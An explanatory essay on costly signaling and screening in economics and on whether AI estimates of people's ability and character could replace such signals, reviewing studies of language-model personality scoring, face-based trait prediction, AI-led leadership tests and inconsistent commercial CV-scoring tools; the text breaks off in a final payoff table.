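# What happens to costly signaling and screening when AI can read human traits directly

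## Costly signals, screening and direct reading

In economics, a costly signal is an act that conveys a hidden quality because the act is harder or more expensive for people who lack that quality. The standard example is earning a university degree. Tailored job applications, long courtships and expensive gifts plausibly work in a similar way, at least in part. People use these signals because employers, partners and strangers cannot observe ability, honesty or conscientiousness, and anyone can claim to have them. If an artificial intelligence (AI) system could estimate such qualities from data about a person, cheaply and in a way that everyone believed, people would have less reason to send costly signals. How much less depends on why the signals work, which economists have been able to explain fairly precisely since the 1970s.

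Economists call the hidden quality a person's *type*. The same person can be a high type for one purpose and a low type for another (a good programmer may be a bad credit risk). Simple models use two types because two are enough to show the mechanism.

### Hidden information

Problems arise when only one side of a deal knows the type. George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars is the classic treatment. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for the economics prize that Akerlof shared with Michael Spence and Joseph Stiglitz, simplifies his argument to two qualities of car. In an invented example, a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, while a bad one is worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to its owner. Both kinds would sell if buyers could tell them apart. But when buyers can't, and half the cars are bad,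 a sensible buyer pays at most the average value to buyers, $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain for sale.

The good cars fail to sell even though nobody has lied, because their owners cannot prove that the cars are good. The same can happen with workers. If employers offer everyone an average wage, able people who could do better on their own may leave the market.

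### Spence's job market

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) worked out how able applicants might distinguish themselves. Spence compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer commits to a wage before finding out what the worker can do. The employer can still observe a good deal about each applicant. Spence uses the term *indices* for attributes the applicant cannot change, such as age or race, and *signals* for those the applicant can change at a cost, such as education.

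In Spence's numerical example, low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. Employers pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce. A unit of education costs a low-ability worker 1 and a high-ability worker 0.5, counting time and effort as well as money. The example also assumes that education adds nothing to output. Hardly anyone believes this about real schools, but it ensures that workers in the example study only to appear high-ability.

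Suppose employers believe that applicants with at least *y\** units of education are high types and that everyone else is a low type. They pay a wage of 2 to applicants at or above *y\** and 1 to those below it. Because education is costly and the wage rises only at *y\**, each applicant chooses between no education and exactly *y\** units.

A low type gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\** with it, so skipping education is at least as good when *y\** ≥ 1. A high type gets 1 without education and 2 − *y\**/2 with it, so studying is worthwhile as long as *y\** ≤ 2.

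| Threshold *y\** | Low type's net pay from studying | High type's net pay from studying | Result (net pay without studying is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | Both types study, and employers discover that they overpay |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | Only high types study |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | Only high types study |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | Nobody studies |

One unit is therefore the least education that separates the two types. If the requirement were 0.9 units, a low type would net 1.1 by studying, more than the 1 it earns without studying, so low types would copy high types and the credential would no longer distinguish them. At exactly one unit, the low type is indifferent. The usual convention is that it then doesn't study, though Spence avoids the tie by requiring slightly more than one unit. One unit costs the high type 0.5, so it nets 1.5 from a wage of 2.

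Any threshold between 1 and 2 can persist if employers all expect it. If they expect 1.5 units, for example, high types supply 1.5 units and employers find that educated workers do produce 2, so they have no reason to lower the threshold to 1. Competition gives some reason to expect a threshold near 1, because a rival employer could offer slightly less than 2 to people with 1.2 units, and only high types would gain by accepting. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits John Riley with showing, in 1975, that only the least-cost outcome survives when employers experiment with wages in this way.

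Education separates the types here only because it costs them different amounts. Passing for a high type is worth 1 to everybody, so the benefit cannot separate them. If a unit of education cost both types 1, any threshold low enough to attract high types would attract low types too. Economists call the required pattern *single crossing*, meaning that each extra unit of the signal costs the high type less than it costs the low type. The name comes from a graph in which each curve joins the combinations of education and wage that one type finds equally good. A curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once.

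The high type's cost of separating depends on the ratio of the two types' costs, not on their absolute size. Let *a*<sub>L</sub> and *a*<sub>H</sub> be the costs of a unit of education to the low and high type. Low types stop seeking the education once *a*<sub>L</sub>*y\** reaches 1, so the least education that separates the types is 1/*a*<sub>L</sub>, which costs the high type *a*<sub>H</sub>/*a*<sub>L</sub>. If education becomes twice as costly for everyone, the threshold falls to half a unit and the high type's total cost remains 0.5. Raze's lecture slides *Signaling* (2022) give an example in dollars. A low-ability worker is worth $250,000 over a lifetime and a high-ability worker $350,000. A year of college costs them $30,000 and $20,000 respectively, because tuition is the same but weaker students also bear the costs of tutoring, repeated courses and extra stress. Separation then takes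 at least three and a third years, which costs a high-ability student about $67,000, or two-thirds of the $100,000 difference in lifetime value.

### Separating, pooling and waste

The outcome in which only high types study is a *separating equilibrium*, a stable outcome in which different types act differently and so reveal themselves. In a *pooling equilibrium*, different types act alike and employers treat them alike. Spence's example also has pooling equilibria. If half the workers are low types and employers treat education in the ordinary range as uninformative, everyone skips school and earns the average, 1.5. Employers may instead assume that anyone with less than a certain amount of education, up to half a unit in this case, is a low type. Both types then acquire that amount, although employers learn nothing from it. Spence concluded that a job requirement can be stable even when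 it is useless.

Whether high types gain from the chance to signal depends on the share of low types, which determines the wage everyone would earn if nobody signaled. With half the workers low types, this pooled wage is 1.5, the same as a high type nets at the lowest education threshold that separates the types. Any higher threshold leaves everyone worse off than if nobody signaled. With three-quarters low types, the pooled wage is only 1.25, so high types gain by signaling at the lowest threshold. Perri (2015), in *A Primer on Signaling*, holds that signaling occurs only if high types do better by signaling than by earning the average wage. Spence's separating equilibrium does not require that. Once employers treat the absence of education as proof of low ability, a high type who skips school gets 1 instead of the average, and so keeps studying even when everyone would prefer a world without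 degrees. Spence's version seems more useful for thinking about existing institutions, since one high type who stops signaling can't restore the pooled wage.

Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, measure waste by comparing what a person nets by signaling with what they would get by revealing their type at no cost. In the two-type example, a high type would earn 2 if recognized for free and 1 if unrecognized, so the surplus at stake is 1, and signaling wastes half of it. They then let types vary continuously and find that, for a standard family of cost and reward functions, the wasted share is β/(β + σ), where β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived type and σ measures how quickly the cost advantage of higher types grows. The usual textbook case again gives one half. Under the same cost assumptions, making the test harder or the prize bigger does not change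 the wasted share, contrary to the intuition that a tougher exam would discourage excessive signaling.

Calling signaling wasteful needs a qualification, because Frankel and Kartik count only private gains, and sorting people has social value when it puts them in jobs that suit them. Spence accepted that objection but replied that one has to judge signaling against the realistic alternatives. The amount of education that employers expect can also be arbitrary. In another of Spence's examples, men and women have identical abilities and education costs, but employers have come to expect 1.1 units of education from able men and 1.9 from able women. Both beliefs are self-confirming, and they alone leave able men with 1.45 after education costs and able women with 1.05.

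### Other ways of finding out

In signaling, the informed person moves first. *Screening* is what the uninformed side does to find out a person's type, such as giving job applicants an aptitude test. The uninformed side can also offer a menu of options and see which one each person chooses. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, considered insurers who cannot tell accident-prone customers from careful ones. The insurers offer full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. Accident-prone people choose full cover because they expect to need it, and careful people accept partial cover to get the lower price. Car insurance policies with large deductibles sort customers in the same way.

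Careful customers don't have to prove anything separately, but to be recognized they must carry a risk they would rather insure. Rothschild and Stiglitz remark that everyone could be better off if accident-prone people admitted that they were. They also show that a single contract for all customers cannot last, because a rival would lure the careful ones away with a policy that covers slightly less, and that the market may have no equilibrium when accident-prone customers are few. Older writing can use the terms differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that Stiglitz's 1975 article on "screening" dealt with what economists now call signaling.

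*Cheap talk* is a claim that costs nothing to make and that nobody can check. Raze's example is the résumé line about being a detail-oriented, self-motivated team player. Such claims can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, imagine an applicant, Sally, and a company with one demanding job and one undemanding job. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she can say how able she is and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that Sally wants it whatever her ability, she would claim to be able either way. Her claim then carries no information, and costly signaling has a purpose again. In intermediate cases, a person tempted to exaggerate only a little can still say something vague and believable, a result Farrell and Rabin take from earlier work by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel.

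*Verifiable disclosure* is different because the facts limit what a person can show. A tenant who gives a landlord recent payslips spends almost nothing, but the payslips are still convincing because, barring forgery, a tenant without the income has none to give. The tenant can withhold them but can't show better ones. Sobel (2007), in lecture slides also titled *Cheap Talk*, distinguishes the three cases formally. Payoffs don't depend on the message in cheap talk, but they do in Spence's signaling. With verifiable information, the messages available to a person depend on that person's type.

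### Direct reading

*Direct reading* is an AI estimate of a person's type from data about them, such as years of work messages, code, spending records or recorded conversation. Unlike an applicant in Spence's model, the person does not have to do anything costly to prove their type. They also may not know what the data show, whereas a tenant knows what is on their payslips. The estimate is a little like one of Spence's indices because the applicant does not choose it, but people's behavior produces the data, and they can change that behavior once they know who is looking.

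Similar ideas appear in older theory. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2017) modifies Spence's job-market model by giving firms direct but imperfect information about workers, with some firms better informed than others. Frankel and Kartik use the payoff from revealing one's type at no cost as a benchmark, which they call unachievable. Direct reading would approach that limit if it were perfect and free. Near-perfect reading is a hypothetical case, useful for seeing where an argument leads, and should not be taken to describe what any present system can do.

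For direct reading to take over the job of a costly signal, it has to be accurate, cheap and credible to both sides.

Accuracy has two parts. *Validity* is how strongly a measurement correlates with what it is meant to measure or predict, and *precision* is how little random noise it contains. Measuring applicants' height to the millimeter would be precise but have roughly no validity as a measure of honesty. An AI system that gave the same person the same honesty score every time could have the same defect, and its consistency would make the defect harder to notice. In Spence's example, education identifies every worker correctly, which sets a high standard for a direct reading. Real degrees misidentify some workers, so a reading could be more accurate than a degree without being perfect.

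In the example, a high type spends 0.5 on education, so if the worker has to pay for the AI reading, they have no reason to switch to it when it costs more than that. The cost should include anything the worker minds about the process, such as handing over private messages, just as Spence included psychic costs in the cost of schooling. An employer who pays for the reading would instead compare its price with what they gain from knowing the worker's type.

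Credibility is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. The employer must trust the reading enough to base a wage on it, and the applicant must trust that the employer will do so, or the applicant will get the degree anyway as insurance. An employer who runs the system in private could report a low reading in order to pay less, and an applicant who tries several systems could submit only the most flattering result. Even a perfectly accurate reading does not solve this problem if only one side can see it, because the other side is left with a claim it cannot check. In Spence's account, employers keep comparing what they believed about their hires with how the hires turned out, and they might learn whether to trust a reading in the same way. But this would inform only employers, so applicants would need evidence of their own, perhaps from an outside party that runs the assessment and is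 accountable to both sides.

### When AI makes signals easier to fake

AI also helps people produce things that others treat as signals, such as essays, cover letters and code. Faking signals this way narrows the gap in signaling costs between types of applicant, but employers know no more about applicants than before. Direct reading instead reduces the employers' ignorance that made the signal worth sending, without changing what it costs each type to send.

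In the two-type example, faking makes separation more costly for the high type. Suppose an AI tool cuts the low type's cost of a unit of education from 1 to 0.625 but leaves the high type's cost at 0.5. The old threshold of one unit no longer keeps low types out, since they would net 1.375 by meeting it. Separation now takes 1.6 units, so the high type pays 0.8 instead of 0.5 and nets 1.2 instead of 1.5. Employers learn exactly what they learned before. If the low type's cost falls to 0.5, single crossing fails and education can't separate the types.

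Recent models reach the same result in richer settings. In *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren 2026), workers can buy AI output that employers cannot distinguish from the workers' own. Purchases by less able workers raise the standard that more able workers must meet, and unless AI output is very cheap, the most able buy none of it and work harder than they did before AI. When the submitted work has no value in itself, as with most coursework, no worker gains from the tools in the separating equilibrium. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari 2026) adds that pooling can survive when high types would lose more by standing out than they would gain from recognition. Applicants in this model can also offer evidence that AI cannot easily supply, such as a supervised work trial, and high types turn to it first when they want to separate. The AI provider sells a tool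 that makes signals easier to produce and never learns anyone's ability, so the model does not cover direct reading.

An employer can face both changes at once, when applicants write with one AI system and the employer assesses them with another. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin, 2025) considers employers who stop caring about cover letters, but only in the faking case. When both changes are present, the decline alone does not show its cause. Letters may have stopped separating good applicants from bad ones, in which case able applicants lose. Employers may instead have found another way to learn what they wanted to know, and able applicants may well gain from that.

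## How accurately AI reads ability and character

A direct reading can replace a degree as a signal only if it tracks a person's type closely. Researchers usually measure this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when a score has no linear relation to the trait and 1 when it matches the trait perfectly. When AI systems estimate personality from what people write or say, *r* mostly falls between 0.2 and 0.6, with some results near zero and a few higher. The best evidence for a stronger correlation comes from a test in which people perform a task.

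### What a correlation buys

Suppose an employer ranks a large pool of applicants by AI score and picks the top 10%. If scores follow a bell curve, the people picked score about 1.75 standard deviations above the average applicant. (The standard deviation is a measure of spread. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) Their advantage in the trait is smaller, because high scores are partly luck. If the score and the trait follow a joint bell curve, people who score one standard deviation above average are, on average, only *r* standard deviations above average in the trait, where *r* is the correlation between score and trait. The people picked are therefore, on average, 1.75 × *r* standard deviations above the average applicant in the trait.

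| *r* | Average true trait of those picked, in standard deviations above the mean | Percentile of the pool at that level | Share of those picked who are truly in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 70th | 22% |
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 85th | 39% |
| 0.9 | 1.58 | 94th | 69% |

Even a weakly predictive score is useful to an employer with many applicants. At *r* = 0.3, the average person picked outranks 70% of the pool, although with perfect information the employer would have rejected nearly four in five of those picked.

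The same score is much less useful for judging one person. Before seeing a score, an assessor's uncertainty about the trait has a standard deviation of 1. Afterwards, the standard deviation is √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.95 at *r* = 0.3, 0.8 at 0.6 and 0.44 at 0.9. A landlord who has a single applicant and a score with *r* = 0.3 is still about 95% as uncertain as before.

### Self-reports, observers and behavior

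This arithmetic requires the correlation between AI scores and the trait itself. Nobody can observe the trait, so researchers compare AI scores with people's own questionnaire answers, with the opinions of people who know them, or with what they later do.

Most studies check an AI's personality ratings against questionnaires that people fill in about themselves, usually on the Big Five, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, concede that this check is "inherently circular", since the questionnaire has its own biases. If someone wrongly thinks they are reliable, an AI that agrees with them is counted as accurate. Agreement with self-report is still useful to an employer, because job applicants have reasons to flatter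 themselves on a questionnaire, and study volunteers mostly don't. But the volunteers also had little reason to flatter themselves in the text or speech that the AI scored, so the AI may be less accurate for applicants.

*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which people's self-ratings correlated between 0.30 and 0.41 with ratings by peers such as co-workers. An AI system whose ratings correlate at 0.4 with people's self-ratings therefore does about as well as a colleague, which is respectable but leaves a lot of room for error. Agreement with observers is also an imperfect test of accuracy, because a language model could match public opinion of a famous politician by repeating the politician's reputation, and a model that shared observers' prejudices would agree with them more.

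Employers care most about behavior, but fewer studies measure it. Behavior also depends on luck, opportunity and how other people treat the person. If interviewers favor tall candidates, height will predict who gets hired but not how well they work.

Measurement noise complicates all of these comparisons. A measurement's *reliability* is the share of its variation that is not noise. The observed correlation between two measurements equals the correlation between the underlying qualities multiplied by the square root of the product of the measurements' reliabilities. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect reading of the quality it measures would correlate only 0.84 with its scores. Low correlations are therefore sometimes due to an unreliable questionnaire.

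### Text, conversation and interviews

Early work used people's social media activity, such as Facebook Likes. General-purpose language models later removed the need to train a special system. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, Peters and Matz (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook status updates and asked for Big Five scores without providing worked examples (*zero-shot* scoring). According to Matšenas and colleagues, the models' scores correlated with self-reports at 0.29 to 0.33.

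Interviews are closer to the evidence an employer would have. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) had GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model from Meta and a DeepSeek model infer personality from 518 interviews in which American adults talked about recent experiences, many of them stressful. They compared the results with a ten-item Big Five questionnaire from the same session. The highest correlation was 0.27 for a single item, "tends to be lazy", and 0.25 for a whole trait, conscientiousness.

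The scores were nonetheless very consistent. When the researchers ran a related model, GPT-4o Mini, three times on the same material, its conscientiousness scores agreed perfectly from run to run. But they had little validity, since their correlation with the speakers' own answers was at most about 0.2. Most correlations were below 0.06 when the model read 100 tokens (word fragments) of an interview. They were highest at 1,000 tokens, and the full transcript brought no further gain.

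A follow-up on the same interviews got much better results by training the model on the task. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1 mini on four-fifths of the interviews and the speakers' questionnaire scores, then tested it on the remaining fifth, about 104 people. They also fitted a simple regression to embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning. The table gives correlations with self-report.

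| Trait | GPT-5 mini, zero-shot | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two training runs) | Regression on the best embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69 and 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42 and 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39 and 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09 and −0.14 | 0.06 |

A correlation of 0.72 would be excellent, but there are reasons to doubt it would hold for an ordinary pool of applicants. The conscientiousness questionnaire had a reliability of about 0.69, so even a perfect reading of the trait would not be expected to correlate with it much above 0.83. The fine-tuned model came surprisingly close to that limit.

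The makeup of the sample is one possible explanation. The interviews came from five separate studies, which asked different questions of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and other adults. If average scores also differed between the groups, a model could do well partly by recognizing which group a speaker belonged to. Consistent with this, a regression on a smaller set of embeddings predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 people (0.58) than after training on all 414 (0.48), whereas a model learning subtle signs of character should improve with more examples. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their fixed settings may explain the pattern, and they warn that results from the pooled sample may not apply equally to any single population. Testing the model within one group, such as the firefighters, would help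 show whether it relies on differences between groups.

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also reports an advantage from training, in a different sample. Agreement with self-report rose as researchers customized their models more, and zero-shot scoring performed worst.

Zero-shot scoring worked better in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026), which used seven commercial models to score recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores matched self-reports at least as closely as established benchmarks, including the usual agreement between people's self-reports and ratings by those who know them. Agreement was strongest when the researchers averaged the scores of all the models. The scores also predicted daily behavior and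 mental health.

The University of Michigan's press release, *Say what’s on your mind, and AI can tell*, says the study had more than 160 participants and compared the AI with agreement levels from other research, not with judgments from friends or family. The release nevertheless opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their family and friends do. It also says researchers have yet to test outcomes including success in relationships, education and careers.

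*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* (Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues, 2026) applies the diary method to psychological problems. For about two weeks, 108 people spent a minute a day describing the day's most significant event. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored the transcripts, and the researchers averaged the scores. The correlation between these scores and the participants' own daily reports averaged 0.42 across five kinds of problem and was highest, at 0.61, for negative emotions. The AI scores in every category were also related to problems that trained clinical interviewers had found separately, which is better evidence than agreement with self-reports alone.

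It is unclear why zero-shot scoring did well on diaries and badly on interviews. The amount of text can't explain it, because the interviews were longer, averaging nearly 3,000 words per person compared with about 1,800 for the diaries. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may reveal more when they talk freely than when they answer set questions. Differences in method may also matter. The diary researchers averaged scores over several models and many days, which reduces noise, and compared them with reports from the same days. The interview researchers scored one conversation with one model at a time, usually a small model, and compared the scores with a questionnaire with only two items per trait.

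An AI system can also ask the questions itself. Matšenas and colleagues had 33 volunteers hold 20 short conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash about everyday subjects, such as a recent mistake or something they had to get done that week. A second model scored the transcripts, and its scores correlated with those from a 50-item questionnaire at between 0.38 for agreeableness and 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval around the lower figure runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.64, so the study can't show whether guided conversation measures personality more accurately than a transcript does. Participants rated the AI's profile and the questionnaire's as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. This suggests that people might accept such an assessment, but they can also find an inaccurate profile convincing.

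People have an image to keep up at work, which may make them harder to read. Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, recorded 374 people at workplace training sessions in China. Each person looked at a picture full of characters and said which one they most resembled at work, in their family and among friends, and which they liked most and least. Scores from the best of four scoring methods had an average correlation of only 0.26 with those from a 60-item questionnaire. Extraversion was the easiest trait to read and openness the hardest.

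The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but even a much better model can't recover information that a person's words don't contain.

### Faces

Guenzel and colleagues estimated personality from a single photograph rather than from speech or behavior, using an algorithm that another group had trained on volunteers' photos and questionnaire answers. In that group's own validation, the algorithm's scores correlated between 0.14 and 0.36 with self-reports. With correlations in that range, people the algorithm scored in the top 10% on a trait would average between 0.25 and 0.63 standard deviations above the mean on the self-reported trait.

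The researchers applied the algorithm to the LinkedIn photos of 96,909 MBA graduates of leading American schools and called the resulting scores the "Photo Big 5". In their first jobs, men in the fifth with the most favorable combination of scores earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth. For women, the gap was 11.8%. After the researchers accounted for race, age, attractiveness, features of the photo and the school attended, the gaps shrank to 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. For comparison, the gap between Black and White graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women. The scores had little to do with grades or admission test results, so they measure something other than academic ability. In the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers add that people tend to enter occupations that value their traits, and earn more when they do.

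These results are weaker evidence about personality than they may seem. The graduates never took a personality test, so the evidence that the scores measure personality comes from the volunteers. A data company estimated the graduates' pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, so the figures can't show whether one of two people in the same position earns more than the other. The researchers also used the pay data to choose which combination of traits counted as favorable, which makes the gap look somewhat larger than it would in a new group of graduates. They acknowledge that the scores, like grades and school rank, leave most of the variation in careers unexplained.

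A portrait also reflects a person's race, money, grooming and choice of picture. An algorithm could pick up a professional photographer's lighting or an expensive haircut and predict a good salary without detecting any trait. Guenzel and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting for race, attractiveness, apparent age, facial expression, glasses, blur and signs of digital retouching. They also got similar results when they kept only photos very unlikely to have been retouched. In laboratory photographs, the scores were stable whether people smiled or looked neutral.

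They also compared two photos of the same person. For 273 graduates they had both a LinkedIn photo and one from the school's directory, taken on average eight years earlier and often in black and white. A difference of one point between two people's directory scores went with a difference of 0.57 to 0.69 points between their LinkedIn scores, depending on the trait. The scores therefore do not depend entirely on one flattering picture. (The paper also reports figures of 0.93 to 0.96 from lines forced through zero, but these mean little, because nearly all the scores are close to 0.5 and such a line would have a slope near 1 anyway.)

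These replies address photo quality better than social background. Someone from a wealthy family may look well groomed in both pictures, so consistent results across the two don't distinguish class from character. Comparing graduates of the same school removes some differences in background, but the researchers did not adjust for parents' income or clothing.

Employers may also treat people differently because of their faces. The researchers list social perception, along with genes and hormones, as a possible link between face and personality, and leave it to others to identify the mechanism. If managers promote people who look conscientious, a score that detects that look will predict promotion whether or not they are. Adjusting for attractiveness removes only one such bias.

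Guenzel and colleagues say they are not recommending the method for hiring. They note that an algorithm set to give equal outcomes across races and sexes would still reject individuals within each group for features they can hardly change. Guenzel told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that real personal growth might go unnoticed because "it doesn't show up on someone's face", and that people would then have less reason to attempt it.

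### Performance on tasks

The strongest result comes from observing people perform a task. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested whether success in leading AI agents predicts success in leading people. They randomly assigned each of 249 leaders to six teams of three human followers and measured how the teams performed. Because the followers kept changing, a leader whose teams repeatedly did well was probably the reason for the teams' success. Each leader also led AI followers through six similar puzzles, and half the leaders did this part first.

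In each puzzle the group had to reach a diagnosis, such as why a machine had failed, from clues scattered among its members, so no one could solve it alone. The leader had to question the others, manage the time and put a probability on each possible answer. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, and those one standard deviation below solved 10%.

Leaders' scores with AI followers correlated 0.67 with their scores with human followers, or 0.81 after correcting for noise in both tests. The corrected figure describes how closely the two underlying skills are related. An employer would have to use noisy AI-test scores to select for skill at leading people, so the relevant correlation lies between 0.67 and 0.81. If the two tests are equally noisy, it is about 0.74, and the top 10% of scorers on the AI test would average 1.3 standard deviations above the mean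 in skill at leading people.

Both tests used the same kind of puzzle, so some of this agreement reflects puzzle skill. The researchers therefore measured each leader's individual puzzle skill, reasoning ability and typing speed beforehand and removed their influence. The correlation fell to 0.52, or 0.69 after correction, which suggests that the AI test also captures something about how people lead. Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth in their teams, whether the followers were human or AI, but they did not use more words. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human teams, but not with AI ones.

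The test captures only a narrow sample of leadership, because participants lead one kind of puzzle in a laboratory. Weidmann and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say the next step is to check the scores against success in real organizations. The test is also screening rather than direct reading, because the person has to perform a task. AI makes it cheaper by replacing the many human followers it would otherwise need.

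### Identical CVs, different scores

Commercial products may perform worse than research systems. In January and February 2026, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, which score applicants on how well they match a job. Two staff members acted as candidates, one for a legal job and one for a technical job. According to the group's *Technical Annex* (2026), the testers posted ten identical listings for each job and sent the same CV to all of them, then sent ten copies of the CV to a single listing.

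Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) reports that both platforms gave different scores to identical CVs. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected. CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job advertisement scored higher than the candidates' own, even though the ChatGPT versions left out the names of employers and universities.

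Talenteria (2026) replied that AI evaluations of qualitative material can vary somewhat, and that qualified human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It said it does not deliberately favor AI-written CVs, but that a CV tailored to the advertisement may appear to fit better because it contains more matching terms. The company used GPT-4-generation models at the time of the test. It has since moved to the GPT-5 family and now lets recruiters override a score.

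Inconsistency limits how accurate a score can be. If half the variation in scores is noise, the reliability is 0.5 and the correlation with any trait can't exceed 0.71. Privacy International's test included only two candidates, too few to estimate the actual reliability, which requires comparing the spread of scores for one CV with the spread across many candidates. This kind of noise is fairly easy to reduce. In the hypothetical case above, averaging five independent scores of each CV would raise the reliability to 0.83 and the maximum correlation to 0.91.

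Averaging would not help with the AI-written CVs. If a system rewards the wording of the advertisement, it will do so every time, and the average will contain the same error.

### Why honesty and loyalty are harder to read

Ability is in one respect easier to assess than character, because a task can have a right answer. A correct solution is good evidence of ability, since someone who lacks the ability can't produce one without help. Good conduct under observation is much weaker evidence of honesty, because a dishonest person can choose to behave honestly while someone is watching.

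Honesty is harder to measure than ability, which researchers can test with questions that have correct answers. People reveal how honest they are when they could gain by cheating and nobody would find out. Such situations are uncommon, and successful cheating often leaves no record. An AI system trained on known cases of fraud would learn to recognize people who get caught, and they may differ from people who don't. Questionnaires don't solve this problem, because dishonest people may lie on them too.

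Yang and Li's recordings show how self-presentation can make traits harder to read. When participants talked about the characters they liked and disliked, they mostly expressed ideals or moral norms rather than describing their own behavior. Direct scoring by a language model tended to overrate people who had described themselves as low in agreeableness or conscientiousness, who are the people an employer would most want to identify. Ringwald and colleagues found a related difficulty with antagonism, which covers aggression and other hostile behavior. The AI's antagonism scores were related to participants' own reports, but the two were associated differently with other measures, so they may not capture quite the same thing.

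The evidence is mixed, since the fine-tuned interview model did best on conscientiousness and agreeableness. But the model was scored against self-reports from volunteers with nothing to gain, so the test could not show whether it would recognize someone trying to mislead it. A long record of behavior might reveal more than an interview. With years of work messages, for instance, an AI system could compare what a person promised with what they delivered, including when they weren't thinking about being assessed.

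Loyalty is even harder to read, because it concerns a particular person or group and depends on what alternatives someone has. The closest measure in any of these studies is how long the MBA graduates stayed in their first job. Guenzel and colleagues found that men with the most favorable photo scores stayed 20% longer than men with the least favorable scores, and that the difference among women was 37%. But someone may stay because they have no better offer. Graduates who looked more extraverted tended to leave sooner and also to earn more, which may mean only that they had more chances to leave.

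## When direct reading replaces a costly signal, and when it does not

People send costly signals because others cannot observe their traits. AI that reads those traits directly would remove this reason for signaling, and people who stopped would save the time and money they now spend on it. But signaling may continue if the readings are inaccurate. It may also continue when they are accurate, because employers may go on expecting the old signal or people may start sending a new one.

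### Hanson's puzzle

In *Signaling Gains From Transparency*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes something close to direct reading, but without AI judgment. He imagines that anyone could use face recognition to look up a stranger's official records, including net worth, IQ scores and health test results. People now convey these things through expensive clothes, large vocabularies, sport and heavy drinking. Hanson argues that observers could learn the same things with less money and effort by looking up the facts.

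He is puzzled that people rarely use IQ tests, medical tests or bank statements to impress anyone, even though these already exist. He suggests that inertia and hypocrisy are the reasons. Inertia matters because a person who tries to change how everyone shows off can look socially clueless. Hypocrisy matters because people aren't supposed to brag, so they prefer displays they can explain away. Someone with a large vocabulary can claim to be expressing themselves precisely, but it is much harder to find an innocent reason for showing people a bank statement.

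If norms against bragging are the obstacle, direct reading gets around them, because people don't have to show anything for an observer to see their traits. That is why Hanson thinks a sufficient loss of privacy would solve the problem. Inertia is harder to overcome, because better information does not by itself change what people expect of each other.

Tests and records may also fail to convey what people want to know. A bank statement shows wealth but not taste. One reader replied to Hanson that people are attracted to the signals themselves, not to the traits behind them, and another that fashion also shows awareness of what is current. Hanson allows that human preferences may have evolved to respond to particular surface behaviors, and that losing privacy may have big disadvantages. If people value the display for its own sake, they will keep buying the clothes even when AI can read wealth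 perfectly. The replacement argument is stronger in hiring, where employers presumably want good work and don't value diplomas for their own sake.

### Payoffs before and after

In the two-type example, low types produce 1, high types produce 2, and high types can separate themselves from low types by getting education that costs them 0.5. Suppose 40% of workers are high types, and that employers can now also use a free, perfect reading of each worker's type that everyone believes.

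| Situation | Low type's payoff | High type's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating: high types study | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Pooling: nobody studies | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Perfect, free reading | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

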